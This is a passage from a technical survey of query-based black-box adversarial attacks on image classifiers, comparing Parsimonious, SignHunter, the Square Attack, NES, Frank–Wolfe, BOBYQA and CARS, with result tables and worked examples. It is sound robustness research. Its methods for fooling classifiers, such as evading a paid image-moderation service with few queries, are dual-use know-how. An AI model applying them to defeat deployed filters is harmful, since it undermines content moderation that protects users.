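| Classifier and aim | ε | Query limit | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, untargeted | 8/255 | 20,000 | 48.0% | 1,261 | 356 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 0.05 | 10,000 | 98.5% | 722 | 237 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 0.03 | 10,000 | 95.9% | 1,129 | 420 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 0.01 | 10,000 | 81.3% | 2,141 | 1,249 |
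| Inception-v3, targeted | 0.05 | 100,000 | 99.9% | 7,485 | 5,373 |

The CIFAR-10 classifier had undergone adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust. A 20-step PGD attack with full access to this network succeeded on 47.2% of the images, slightly fewer than Parsimonious. On Inception-v3 with ε = 0.01, however, PGD succeeded on 99.5%. Converged PGD perturbations lie mostly at corners, so many of the images on which Parsimonious failed probably had suitable corners that it did not find in 10,000 queries.

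### SignHunter

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, treat the search as guessing the signs of the gradient. Their algorithm, SignHunter, starts from an arbitrary choice of signs and flips all of them. It then flips the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, down to single coordinates, and undoes any flip that makes the attack worse.

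Flipping a block of signs helps if the slopes where the signs are wrong have a larger total size than the slopes where they are right. Suppose all the slopes have the same size, and the starting signs are right throughout the first half of the image and wrong throughout the second. SignHunter then needs at most three flips to correct them all, while flipping coordinates one at a time would take n + 1 queries. If right and wrong signs are mixed evenly, flipping large blocks reveals little and the search has to continue to smaller ones.

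If the loss is close to linear, the method is guaranteed to do at least as well as the fast gradient sign method after a full pass. But a full pass takes at least about 2n queries, and testing the coordinates one by one would give the same signs in n + 1, so the guarantee doesn't explain why the attack is fast. In practice the attack usually succeeds long before the pass is complete, because it doesn't need all the signs. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly set the signs of the steepest 30% of coordinates correctly and the rest at random, making about 65% of the signs right overall, the perturbation fooled their classifiers on about 70% of images.

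Against an undefended classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), with ε = 0.3, SignHunter succeeded on every image, using an average of 12 queries. It was much less successful against two adversarially trained networks from public challenges. With up to 5,000 queries per image, it reduced their accuracy to 91.47% on MNIST and 47.16% on CIFAR-10. The best white-box attacks at the time reduced accuracy to 88.56% and 44.71%, respectively.

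SignHunter also shows how closely the corner assumption depends on the norm. Under a Euclidean limit, it still changes every coordinate by the same amount. For a 28-by-28 digit with a budget of 3, this amount is about 0.11, although the same budget would allow ten pixels to change by 0.9 each. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the Euclidean version of SignHunter on an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. At a Euclidean budget of 2.5, the network was 94.9% accurate against SignHunter and 2.4% accurate against the Euclidean version of the Square Attack.

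### The Square Attack

The Square Attack replaces the ordered search with random proposals. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each stripe and colour channel. At each later step it

1. picks a square of the current size at a random position;
2. chooses a random sign for each colour channel and sets the whole square to +ε or −ε in that channel;
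3. queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if the loss is lower than the best so far.

The code does the second step by adding +2ε or −2ε to the current perturbation and clipping the result. Adding 2ε moves a coordinate from −ε to +ε, and clipping keeps it at +ε if it was already there. Coordinates near black or white stop at the edge of the valid range instead. The loss is the margin s₀ − s*, and the attack stops as soon as the loss is negative.

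The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. For ImageNet, each square starts by covering 5% of the image. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves the covered area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. On a 224-by-224 image, the side of the square falls from 50 pixels to 35 after ten steps, to 18 after 200, and finally to 3.

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because they suit convolutional networks, whose first layer passes small filters over the image. A change affects a filter most if it covers the filter's whole window, and a square covers the most whole windows for a given number of changed pixels. With 3-by-3 filters, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 whole windows, a 3-by-12 rectangle contains ten, and a 2-by-18 strip contains none.

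They tested each design choice on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.05:

| Pixels changed per step | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
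| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Every version succeeded on every image, so failures don't distort the means. Grouping the pixels into a square made by far the largest difference. The paper also proves that a version with independent signs converges to a point where the gradient is small, if the loss is smooth and there are no limits on the perturbation. The proof does not cover the faster version with one sign per channel.

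On three undefended ImageNet networks, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the corner searches compared as follows:

| Attack | Network | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | Inception-v3 | 1.5% | 722 | 237 |
| SignHunter | Inception-v3 | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square | Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| SignHunter | ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
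| Square | ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| SignHunter | VGG-16-BN | 0.3% | 95 | 43 |
| Square | VGG-16-BN | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The Parsimonious figures come from Moon and colleagues' own experiment on a different sample of images. The median of 1 on VGG-16-BN means that the random stripes fooled the network on at least half the images before the search began.

The Square Attack can also compete with white-box attacks on defended networks, but it takes much more computation. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with ε = 0.3, it reduced accuracy to 88.25%, against 88.13% for the best white-box attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it up to 50 times per image with 20,000 queries each time, for a total of up to a million queries per image.

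### A 4-by-4 example

In this example, a grey image has 4 by 4 pixels, ε = 0.1, and every pixel is far enough from black and white to move by ε in either direction. The loss is 1 + Σ gᵢδᵢ, and the attack succeeds when the loss is negative. The grids below show the slopes gᵢ, the starting stripes and the final perturbation.

```
   slopes g           start          end

  2   1  −1  −2      + − + −       − − + −
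  3   2  −2  −1      + − + −       − − + −
 −1  −2   1   2      + − + −       + + + −
  1  −1   2   1      + − + −       + + + −
```

The attacker doesn't know the slopes and sees only the loss. With 2-by-2 squares, the Square Attack might proceed like this:

| Query | Proposal | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stripes | 1.5 | Starting point |
| 2 | Set the top-left square to −0.1 | 0.5 | Accept |
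| 3 | Set the top-right square to −0.1 | 1.1 | Reject |
| 4 | Set the bottom-left square to +0.1 | −0.1 | Accept; attack succeeds |

In query 2, only the left column of the square changes, because the stripes had already set the other column to −0.1. The two pixels in the left column have slopes of 2 and 3, and each moves by 0.2, so the loss falls by 0.2 × 5 = 1. Query 3 moves two pixels with slopes of −1 and −2 in the wrong direction. This raises the loss by 0.6, so the attack restores them. Query 4 lowers the loss by 0.6.

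The attack succeeds in four queries, while estimating the gradient by forward differences would take 17. Five of the 16 signs are wrong at the end, and the best corner would have a loss of −1.5. The example favours the attack because neighbouring slopes mostly share a sign. If the signs alternated in a chessboard pattern and all the slopes had the same size, setting any 2-by-2 square to a single value would contribute nothing to the loss.

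On the same image, Parsimonious would start with every pixel at −0.1, where the loss is 0.5. Changing the top-right block to +0.1 lowers the loss to −0.7, which is enough for the attack to succeed. If the search continued, changing the bottom-left block would lower the loss to −1.3, and only the last 0.2 of possible reduction would require splitting a block into single pixels.

### Results since 2020

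The 2019 figures come mostly from undefended convolutional networks, and the ranking changes on defended ones. In targeted attacks, Ughi and colleagues found that the Square Attack usually did best on undefended networks and Parsimonious on adversarially trained ones. On a defended ImageNet network with ε = 0.1, Parsimonious succeeded on 33% of images within 15,000 queries, compared with 7% for the Square Attack. *RobustBlack* (2024), a benchmark of black-box attacks, also warns that the Square Attack's performance varies across architectures and that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks.

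*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) kept the search over corners but changed the shape of the blocks. The attack divides the image into superpixels, compact groups of pixels with similar colours. It starts with +ε everywhere, flips the sign of one superpixel in one colour channel at a time, and keeps the flip unless the attack gets worse. Once it has tried every superpixel, it divides the image again into about four times as many. Computing the superpixels requires no queries because it uses only the original image.

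They compared the attacks on 19 ImageNet models, most of them defended, with ε = 4/255. The figures for two ResNet-50 models show the general pattern:

| Model | Iterations | Parsimonious | SignHunter | Square | Superpixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100 | 33.9% | 50.1% | 47.6% | 47.5% |
| Undefended | 1,000 | 72.0% | 80.8% | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 100 | 41.2% | 42.0% | 40.4% | 44.4% |
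| Adversarially trained | 1,000 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.7% | 50.2% |

Oe and colleagues call these success rates, but they are robust errors because they include images the model already got wrong. This is probably why the defended model appears easier to fool than the undefended one in the first entry of the Parsimonious column, at 100 iterations. SignHunter does well early and then falls behind the Square Attack. At 1,000 iterations, superpixels beat the best older attack by an average of 2.1 percentage points, so the choice of blocks still matters, but this is a modest improvement over the 2019 methods.

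Other researchers have used the Square Attack's proposals in different ways. *Curvature-Aware Derivative-Free Optimization* takes its starting point and search directions from a similar distribution but estimates how far to move along each direction. On MNIST it averaged 1,169 queries against the Square Attack's 1,297, but counting each failure as the full 10,000 queries narrows the gap to 1,426 against 1,453. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) moves a group of candidate solutions through the same space of squares. On one ImageNet network it failed on 1.2% of images and averaged 227 queries, while the Square Attack failed on 0.3% and averaged 197.

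The choice of loss also matters. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) argues that the Square Attack's usual loss steers it towards the nearest wrong class, and that with cross-entropy it lacks this guidance and drifts. The 2019 attacks remain reference points. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, still describes the Square Attack as very powerful and query-efficient.

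### Where the savings come from

Restricting each coordinate to two values removes the need to choose a step size and keeps the perturbation at full strength throughout the search. Grouping coordinates into blocks that share a sign reduces the number of signs to find. Parsimonious starts with 192 signs on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although an image for Inception-v3 has 87 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image. If the attack succeeds at this stage, it has changed nearly every coordinate using only 192 binary choices.

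This kind of efficiency does not depend on a sparse perturbation or a sparse gradient. Citing earlier measurements, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly assume that the gradients of neural networks are not sparse, so they give every coordinate a sign.

Each Square Attack update is sparse because it changes only the coordinates inside one square. But in the ResNet-50 experiment, scattered updates of the same size needed more than four times as many queries, so the attack needed fewer queries because the changed pixels were grouped together, not because there were few of them.

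Ughi and colleagues also tried the corner searches without blocks, allowing changes only to the 1,000 pixels with the highest local contrast. The attacks still worked on many CIFAR-10 images, but none succeeded on ImageNet within 15,000 queries. Because the test removed the blocks and restricted the pixels at the same time, we can't separate their effects. Choosing the pixels using the classifier's scores might also have worked better than choosing them by contrast.

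## Estimating gradients and fitting models under an ℓ∞ limit

Corner searches try a change and keep it if the loss falls. Other black-box attacks first use queries to learn how the loss behaves around the current image, either by estimating the gradient or by fitting a simple model to the losses observed so far, before choosing a change. Under an ℓ∞ limit, these attacks usually succeed less often than Parsimonious and the Square Attack for the same number of queries, although a model-based attack built on the BOBYQA solver can do better when very few queries are allowed.

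### Coordinate differences

ZOO estimates the slope of the loss in coordinate i from two queries, one on each side of the current image x:

ĝᵢ = (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / (2h).

An attacker who also knows f(x) can use the same two queries to estimate how fast the slope is changing. One version of ZOO uses this curvature to set the step length, as in Newton's method, so it takes longer steps where the loss is closer to a straight line.

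Estimating the slope for every coordinate of an ImageNet photograph would take hundreds of thousands of queries, so ZOO updates a small random batch of coordinates at each step. Chen and colleagues also reduce the number of variables by searching for a low-resolution perturbation and enlarging it, increase the resolution in stages, and more often sample the pixels that seem most important.

ZOO succeeds about as often as the Carlini–Wagner white-box attack it imitates, but each pair of queries gives information about only one variable. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) tested ZOO on 2,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that it often succeeded but used an excessive number of queries.

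### Random directions

An attacker can instead change every coordinate in each query. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, do this with natural evolution strategies (NES). The method replaces the loss at x by its average over random copies x + σu, where the entries of u are independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the size of the change. The gradient of this average is

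E[f(x + σu) u] / σ,

where E means the average over u. This expression contains only function values, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. Pairing each direction with its opposite reduces the noise, and b directions u₁, …, u_b give the estimate

ĝ = (1/(2bσ)) Σⱼ (f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x − σuⱼ)) uⱼ

at a cost of 2b queries. Each term measures the slope along one random direction and multiplies the direction by that slope.

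Suppose the loss is linear in four coordinates, with slopes −3, 2, 0 and 0.5. Two random directions might give these estimates:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True slope | −3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First direction | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Estimate from the first direction | −1.75 | 4.20 | −1.05 | −2.80 |
| Second direction | −0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
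| Estimate from the second direction | −3.42 | 1.52 | 4.18 | 2.28 |
| Average of the two | −2.59 | 2.86 | 1.57 | −0.26 |

The slopes along the first and second directions are −3.5 and 3.8. After four queries, the estimates for the two steepest coordinates have the right signs, the estimate for the third is nonzero although its true slope is zero, and the estimate for the fourth has the wrong sign. Forward differences would give all four slopes exactly in five queries, so random directions make sense only when n is much larger than the number of queries the attacker can make.

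The attack then moves every coordinate by a fixed amount η against the sign of its estimated slope and clips the result to the ℓ∞ limit. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception-v3, with ε = 0.05, a random target class for each image, and a limit of one million queries. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, about 4% of the number needed to estimate one gradient by forward differences. They reported an improvement of two to three orders of magnitude over earlier attacks based on gradient estimation.

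Savings of this size matter when a service charges for queries. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of an image-moderation service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, a million queries would cost about $2,400 and the median NES attack about $22.

The same estimator works when the classifier returns less information, but it needs far more queries. If the attacker sees only the top class and its score, the attack starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original, keeping the target class on top. This version succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. If the attacker sees only the label, the attack estimates a score from how often the label stays the same when random noise is added. This version succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

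### How the noise grows with n

When the loss is linear, the NES estimate is correct on average. Its variance in coordinate i is

(‖g‖₂² + gᵢ²) / b,

where ‖g‖₂² is the sum of all the squared slopes. Most of the noise in one coordinate therefore comes from the slopes of the others, because every query changes all of them together. Adding up the variances over the coordinates gives (n + 1)‖g‖₂²/b, which is why the total error grows with n.

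Suppose the loss has slopes of the same size s along all 268,203 coordinates of an Inception-v3 image, and the attacker estimates them using 25 directions, or 50 queries. The standard deviation of each estimate is then about 104 times the slope, and only about 50.4% of the estimated signs are right. Under an ℓ∞ limit, using these noisy signs is still far better than measuring a few slopes exactly. With the same 50 queries, the attacker could measure 25 slopes by central differences and move those 25 coordinates by ε, lowering a linear loss by 25εs. Moving all the coordinates by ε according to the noisy signs lowers it by about 2,070εs on average, which is more than 80 times as much.

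The share of correct signs exceeds 50% by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of directions. In the same example, about 4,200 directions, or 8,400 queries, are enough to get 55% of the signs right, which gives a tenth of the greatest possible reduction in the loss. An attack that needs no larger reduction can stop after 3% of the queries that a full forward-difference gradient requires. The number of queries needed still grows in proportion to n, and so with the size of the image. Real slopes are unequal and change during the attack, but the calculated number of queries is similar to the median that Ilyas and colleagues observed.

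### The black-box Frank–Wolfe attack

The Frank–Wolfe attack, by a team led by a different Chen from ZOO's, uses the same kind of estimate but moves in another way. Chen and colleagues start from δ = 0 and repeat four steps:

1. Estimate the gradient q from b random directions, drawn either from a normal distribution or from the unit sphere.
2. Mix the new estimate with the earlier ones: m ← βm + (1 − β)q, where β is between 0 and 1.
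3. Find the atom that minimises the linear loss with slopes m. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this is the corner v = −ε sign(m).
4. Move part of the way to this atom: δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv.

Step 2, the momentum step, lets the attacker reuse old queries. If the gradient stayed constant and β were 0.9, the running average would eventually have one nineteenth of the variance of a single estimate. In practice the gradient shifts as the attack changes the image, so older estimates are partly out of date.

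Step 4 keeps the perturbation within the budget without a projection, because a convex combination of two allowed points is also allowed. It also shrinks the existing perturbation slightly at each iteration. With γ = 0.1, a coordinate whose estimated sign never changes reaches 65% of the budget after ten steps, while one whose sign keeps flipping stays near zero. In white-box attacks on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05, the average ℓ∞ size of the perturbation was 0.019 for Frank–Wolfe and 0.049 for projected gradient descent. The difference almost disappeared on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where the sizes were 7.48/255 and 7.49/255 against a limit of 8/255.

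After k steps, the perturbation is a sparse combination of the starting point and at most k corners, but the perturbation itself is usually not sparse.

The same framework covers other norms. Chen and colleagues show that for an ℓp limit with p above 1, the best step changes coordinate i in proportion to |mᵢ|^(1/(p − 1)). The exponent approaches zero as p grows, so the changes become equal in size. When p approaches 1, the exponent grows without bound, and nearly all of the change goes to the coordinate with the largest |mᵢ|.

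#### The convergence guarantee

Chen and colleagues measure progress by the Frank–Wolfe gap, which is the largest decrease in the linearised loss that any move within the allowed set could achieve. Under an ℓ∞ limit it equals

ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ,

where g is the true gradient at the current point. The gap is zero exactly when no allowed move lowers the loss to first order. They prove that after T steps the expected value of the smallest gap so far is at most a constant divided by √T, under these assumptions:

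- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved.
- The allowed set has a finite diameter D.
- The gradient at the all-zero input has length at most G.
- Every gradient estimate uses b = Tn random directions, with a suitably small probing step.

Chen and colleagues give the total number of queries as T²n, which is linear in n. Since each direction takes two queries, the actual count is 2T²n. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps and sixteen times as many queries. Calling the count linear in n also treats the diameter D as fixed, but the ℓ∞ ball has a diameter of 2ε√n, which grows with n.

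The guarantee has little bearing on the attack Chen and colleagues ran. For 100 steps against Inception-v3, it would require 26.8 million directions per step, but the experiments worked with as few as 25. Momentum helps in practice but worsens the bound, because the constant contains the factor (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 when β is 0.9. They also acknowledge that networks are not smooth in general, though they cite evidence that batch normalisation, a common design feature, makes the loss smoother. A small gap also does not mean that the classifier has made a mistake, since the attack may have stopped at a point where no small move helps.

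#### Results

Chen and colleagues compared their attack with NES and with Bandit, which starts from prior assumptions about the gradient. All the attacks were targeted, with a limit of 50,000 queries:

| Attack | Success, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Mean queries over successes | Success, Inception-v3 (ε = 0.05) | Mean queries over successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 96.8% | 3,871 | 88.0% | 23,065 |
| Bandit | 86.1% | 2,020 | 72.0% | 18,295 |
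| Frank–Wolfe, unit sphere | 99.9% | 1,084 | 97.2% | 14,431 |
| Frank–Wolfe, normal | 99.9% | 1,095 | 98.4% | 14,532 |

Bandit succeeded sooner than the other attacks on easy images but did worse on hard ones. Frank–Wolfe had the highest success rate and the lowest mean query count on both datasets, so its lower mean isn't due to failing on more of the hard images. However, Moon and colleagues' Parsimonious succeeded on 99.9% of targeted attacks against Inception-v3 at the same ε, with a mean of 7,485 queries. That experiment used different images and a higher query limit, but it suggests that a corner search needs about half as many queries as Frank–Wolfe.

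Frank–Wolfe had less of an advantage on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255 and a limit of 20,000 queries. It succeeded on 19.0% of targeted attacks with sphere directions and 16.8% with normally distributed ones, compared with 9.4% for NES. NAttack, which learns a distribution of adversarial examples, succeeded slightly more often, at 20.0%, but needed twice as many queries on successful runs. The white-box Frank–Wolfe attack succeeded on only 24.3%, so the black-box version achieved most of the success rate that was possible with gradients.

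### Fitting a model with BOBYQA

Gradient estimation uses the exact losses from its queries once and then discards them, but model-based methods keep them. *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) bases its attack on one such method, BOBYQA (Bound Optimization BY Quadratic Approximation), which Powell published in 2009.

BOBYQA approximates the loss around x, the best image so far, by a quadratic function:

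m(x + p) = a + c · p + ½ pᵀMp.

Here p is a further change to the image, a is a number, c is a list of slopes, and M is a symmetric matrix of curvatures. The model must equal the true loss at every stored sample. Determining a, c and M for an image with n coordinates takes 1 + n + n(n + 1)/2 samples, or 4,723,201 for a CIFAR-10 image. BOBYQA stores fewer samples, so many quadratics fit them. It uses the one whose M differs least from the previous M, measured by the sum of the squared changes in its entries. The first M is all zeros.

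For example, suppose an image has two coordinates, and the attacker has queried the current image and moved each coordinate separately by +0.1 and −0.1, for a total of five samples. These determine the slope and curvature along each coordinate, but not how the coordinates interact, because no sample moves both. The least-change rule therefore leaves the interaction entry of M at its old value, zero. A later sample that moves both coordinates can change it.

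Each iteration then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the model to the stored samples.
2. Minimise the model within a trust region, a limited neighbourhood of the best sample where the model should be reliable, while respecting the limits on each coordinate.
3. Query the classifier at the minimiser.
4. Add this point to the samples and drop the one that is least useful geometrically, so that the number of samples stays the same.

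Only step 3 uses a query.

#### Batches of coordinates

The memory needed to fit the model grows at least as fast as the square of n. For an Inception-v3 image, M has about 36 billion distinct entries, which would take nearly 290 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A CIFAR-10 image needs much less memory, but even a linear model needs n + 1 = 3,073 samples, more than the 3,000 queries that Ughi and colleagues allow. They therefore optimise one batch of 50 variables at a time, holding the rest fixed.

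A full quadratic model of a batch this small would have only 1,326 unknowns, but a linear model worked best in the paper's tests. The attack as tested therefore sets M to zero and does not use BOBYQA's treatment of curvature. The first model for each batch takes 51 queries, one at the current image and one for each variable, as many as a forward-difference gradient restricted to the batch. The attack then uses a few more queries to improve the model. Like the corner searches, this version tends to push coordinates to ±ε.

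The order of the batches affects the number of queries needed. Ughi and colleagues tried choosing the coordinates at random, working through a random division of the image, and starting with the coordinates whose eight neighbours in the same colour channel vary most in intensity. The variance ordering consistently fooled more MNIST and CIFAR-10 images for a given number of queries. They conclude that pixels in high-contrast regions influence the classifier more. Computing the ordering requires no queries because it depends only on the original image.

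#### From coarse blocks to fine ones

Fifty single coordinates make up less than 0.02% of an Inception-v3 image, so changing them has little effect. Ughi and colleagues therefore start with large blocks and give every coordinate in a block the same change, a technique they call hierarchical lifting. The first grid has 2 by 2 blocks in each of the three colour channels, or 12 variables in total. Each later grid has four times as many variables as the one before (48, 192, 768 and so on). At each level the attack adds a finer perturbation to the one it has already found and clips the sum to the valid range.

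On the first grid, fitting a linear model of the whole image takes 13 queries. For a CIFAR-10 image, the first models at the four coarsest levels take 1,042 queries in total, not counting the extra queries used to improve them. The variables correspond to single coordinates only at the fifth level, which has 3,072 variables. Within each level, the attack starts with the blocks whose mean intensity differs most from that of their neighbours, whereas ZOO used the variance inside each block.

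### Five attacks on the same networks

Ughi and colleagues later compared the BOBYQA attack with Parsimonious, Square, Frank–Wolfe and GenAttack. GenAttack is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate perturbations and forms new ones by combining and randomly altering the best. All the attacks were targeted and were run on ResNet-50 models with and without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 images and all nine wrong classes as targets, for 900 attacks at each ε, with a limit of 3,000 queries. The ImageNet experiment used 160 or 200 attacks at each ε, with a limit of 15,000 queries.

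The three leading attacks had these success rates:

| Network | ε | Queries | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normally trained | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, normally trained | 0.005 | 3,000 | 20% | about 13% | about 13% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

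On the normally trained ImageNet network, Parsimonious was on average 4.5 percentage points behind Square. Square led Parsimonious at ε = 0.1 but fell behind it at a smaller ε, where BOBYQA's success rate was 1.42 times Square's. BOBYQA's success rate fell more slowly than any other attack's as ε shrank.

Frank–Wolfe matched the best attacks only on CIFAR-10 with very small budgets. On the normally trained ImageNet network with ε = 0.05, Square's success rate was 1.66 times Frank–Wolfe's. Query limits help explain why Frank–Wolfe did worse here than in Chen and colleagues' own experiment, where it reached 98.4%. Their successful runs on Inception-v3 took 14,532 queries on average, so a limit of 15,000 would have stopped many of them before they succeeded. GenAttack had the lowest success rate everywhere except on ImageNet with ε = 0.1, where it beat Frank–Wolfe.

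The earlier BOBYQA paper reported better results for the method. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.02, BOBYQA's success rate was 1.15 times Square's on an undefended network and 1.59 times Square's on a network defended by defensive distillation. This defence, which trains a second network on the confidence scores of the first, had already been broken by Carlini and Wagner. In the later comparison, Square was clearly ahead on undefended CIFAR-10 even at ε = 0.005. BOBYQA's advantage at small budgets therefore holds in some settings but not for every network.

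#### When only some coordinates may change

Ughi and colleagues also ran BOBYQA without lifting in their test that removed the blocks and restricted changes to 1,000 high-contrast pixels. These "pixels" are probably coordinates, about a third of the image's 3,072, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels and the selection works within each colour channel.

On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, Parsimonious and Square performed almost identically at large budgets, and Parsimonious was more efficient at ε = 0.05. At still smaller ε, BOBYQA succeeded more often than either. On ImageNet, BOBYQA and the corner searches failed on every image. The thousand coordinates they could change make up less than 0.4% of a 299-by-299 colour image, and the ℓ∞ limit let each move by only ε. The attacker knew in advance which coordinates it could change, but it did worse than when it could search the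 whole image.

### Why corner searches usually led

A corner search makes progress with every accepted query, because the perturbation it just tested becomes the current one. A Frank–Wolfe attack with 25 directions uses 50 queries before its first move, and they only measure slopes near the current image. Those slopes can be misleading when ε is large, because the slope may change before a coordinate has moved by ε. Parsimonious and Square avoid this problem by measuring how the loss changes when a whole block moves from one end of its range to the other.

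The shape of the changes may matter as much as the search rule. Square, Parsimonious and BOBYQA all group neighbouring pixels into blocks, while according to Ughi and colleagues, GenAttack and Frank–Wolfe group pixels scattered at random. Scattered changes made the Square Attack much slower, so Frank–Wolfe might have done much better with blocks. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the shape from the effect of the search rule.

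Ughi and colleagues attribute BOBYQA's results at small perturbation budgets to its linear model, which describes the loss more accurately over a smaller ball. This explains BOBYQA's advantage over Square well. If the loss is nearly linear, 51 queries are enough to find the best sign for each of 50 variables, so the attack can set them all at once. When Square rejects a proposed change, it ignores how much worse the change would have made the loss, although the query measured this. Wasting this information matters more when the budget is small, because the attack then needs to get more of the signs right.

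The explanation is weaker for Parsimonious, which also measures its variables one by one and would choose the same signs if the loss were exactly linear. Parsimonious does need more queries because it measures each variable again before changing it, which takes about 75 queries for 50 variables if half of them need changing. BOBYQA also starts with 12 blocks instead of 192 and works through them in order of variance. In the experiment without blocks, the difference in starting grids disappears but BOBYQA still leads at small budgets, which suggests that the coarse starting grid is not the whole reason for its lead.

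### Estimating the step length: CARS

Random-direction attacks also have to decide how far to move. *Curvature-Aware Derivative-Free Optimization* does this with a method called CARS, which queries the classifier on both sides of x along a random direction u, at x + ru and x − ru. It computes a slope and a curvature along that line:

d = (f(x + ru) − f(x − ru)) / (2r)

h = (f(x + ru) − 2f(x) + f(x − ru)) / r².

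The method then proposes the point x − (d/(L̂h))u, where L̂ is a safety factor that the user chooses. Suppose f(x) is 1.00, the two queries give 0.96 and 1.06, and r is 0.1. The slope is −0.5 and the curvature is 2, so with L̂ = 1 the method proposes moving 0.25 along u. CARS queries this point too and keeps whichever of the four images has the lowest loss, so the loss never rises. Each iteration takes three queries for any n. If the directions are single coordinates, the method is essentially the Newton version of ZOO.

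CARS uses a fixed number of queries per iteration, but its bound on the number of iterations grows in proportion to n for coordinate, normal or spherical directions. That holds even though the convergence proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which a classifier does not have. For its attacks, CARS therefore borrows the Square Attack's starting point and directions, which suit convolutional networks.

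The comparison used untargeted attacks on all 10,000 MNIST test images, with ε = 0.2, a two-layer convolutional network and a limit of 10,000 queries. Some of the figures came from an earlier paper:

| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Mean queries | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 93.95% | 11,700 | 11,804 | Earlier paper |
| NES | 88.39% | 2,450 | 4,584 | Earlier paper |
| ZOHA-Gauss | 91.69% | 1,400 | 2,586 | Earlier paper |
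| Stochastic three points | 53.64% | 2,193 | 3,141 | New experiment |
| Nesterov–Spokoiny | 67.72% | 1,105 | 2,044 | New experiment |
| Square | 98.21% | 1,060 | 1,297 | New experiment |
| CARS | 97.09% | 717 | 1,169 | New experiment |

In the original table, an asterisk marks the rows taken from the earlier paper, which introduced ZOHA, an attack that estimates curvature in many directions. ZOO's median and mean over successful attacks are both above 10,000, which is impossible under the limit in the new experiments, so ZOO must have had a higher limit. Its 93.95% is therefore not comparable with Square's 98.21%, and the table is weak evidence about how ZOO, NES and ZOHA rank against the rest.

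The rows from the new experiment can be compared with each other. The Nesterov–Spokoiny method, which estimates slopes along random directions, failed on almost a third of the images, while Square failed on fewer than 2%. CARS used Square's directions and had a clearly lower median than Square, so its result supports estimating the step length but gives little support to unstructured random directions.

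Rankings among attacks that estimate curvature can also depend on whether query counts are compared by mean or median. In *Zeroth-Order Randomized Subspace Newton Methods* (2022), a version of ZOHA had a lower median query count than a method called ZO-RSN in untargeted MNIST attacks, but a higher mean because it needed very many queries on a minority of images.

### Later comparisons

Later results support the ranking of Square above NES. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) compared four attacks on three ImageNet networks under an ℓ∞ limit. Square had the lowest failure rate and the lowest mean number of queries on all three, and never failed on ResNet-50 or VGG-16-BN. NES was the worst of the four, with failure rates between 6.5% and 13.2% and mean query counts between 918 and 1,763. On normally trained CIFAR-10 networks,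 all four attacks succeeded almost every time, so these networks are a poor test of which attack is stronger.

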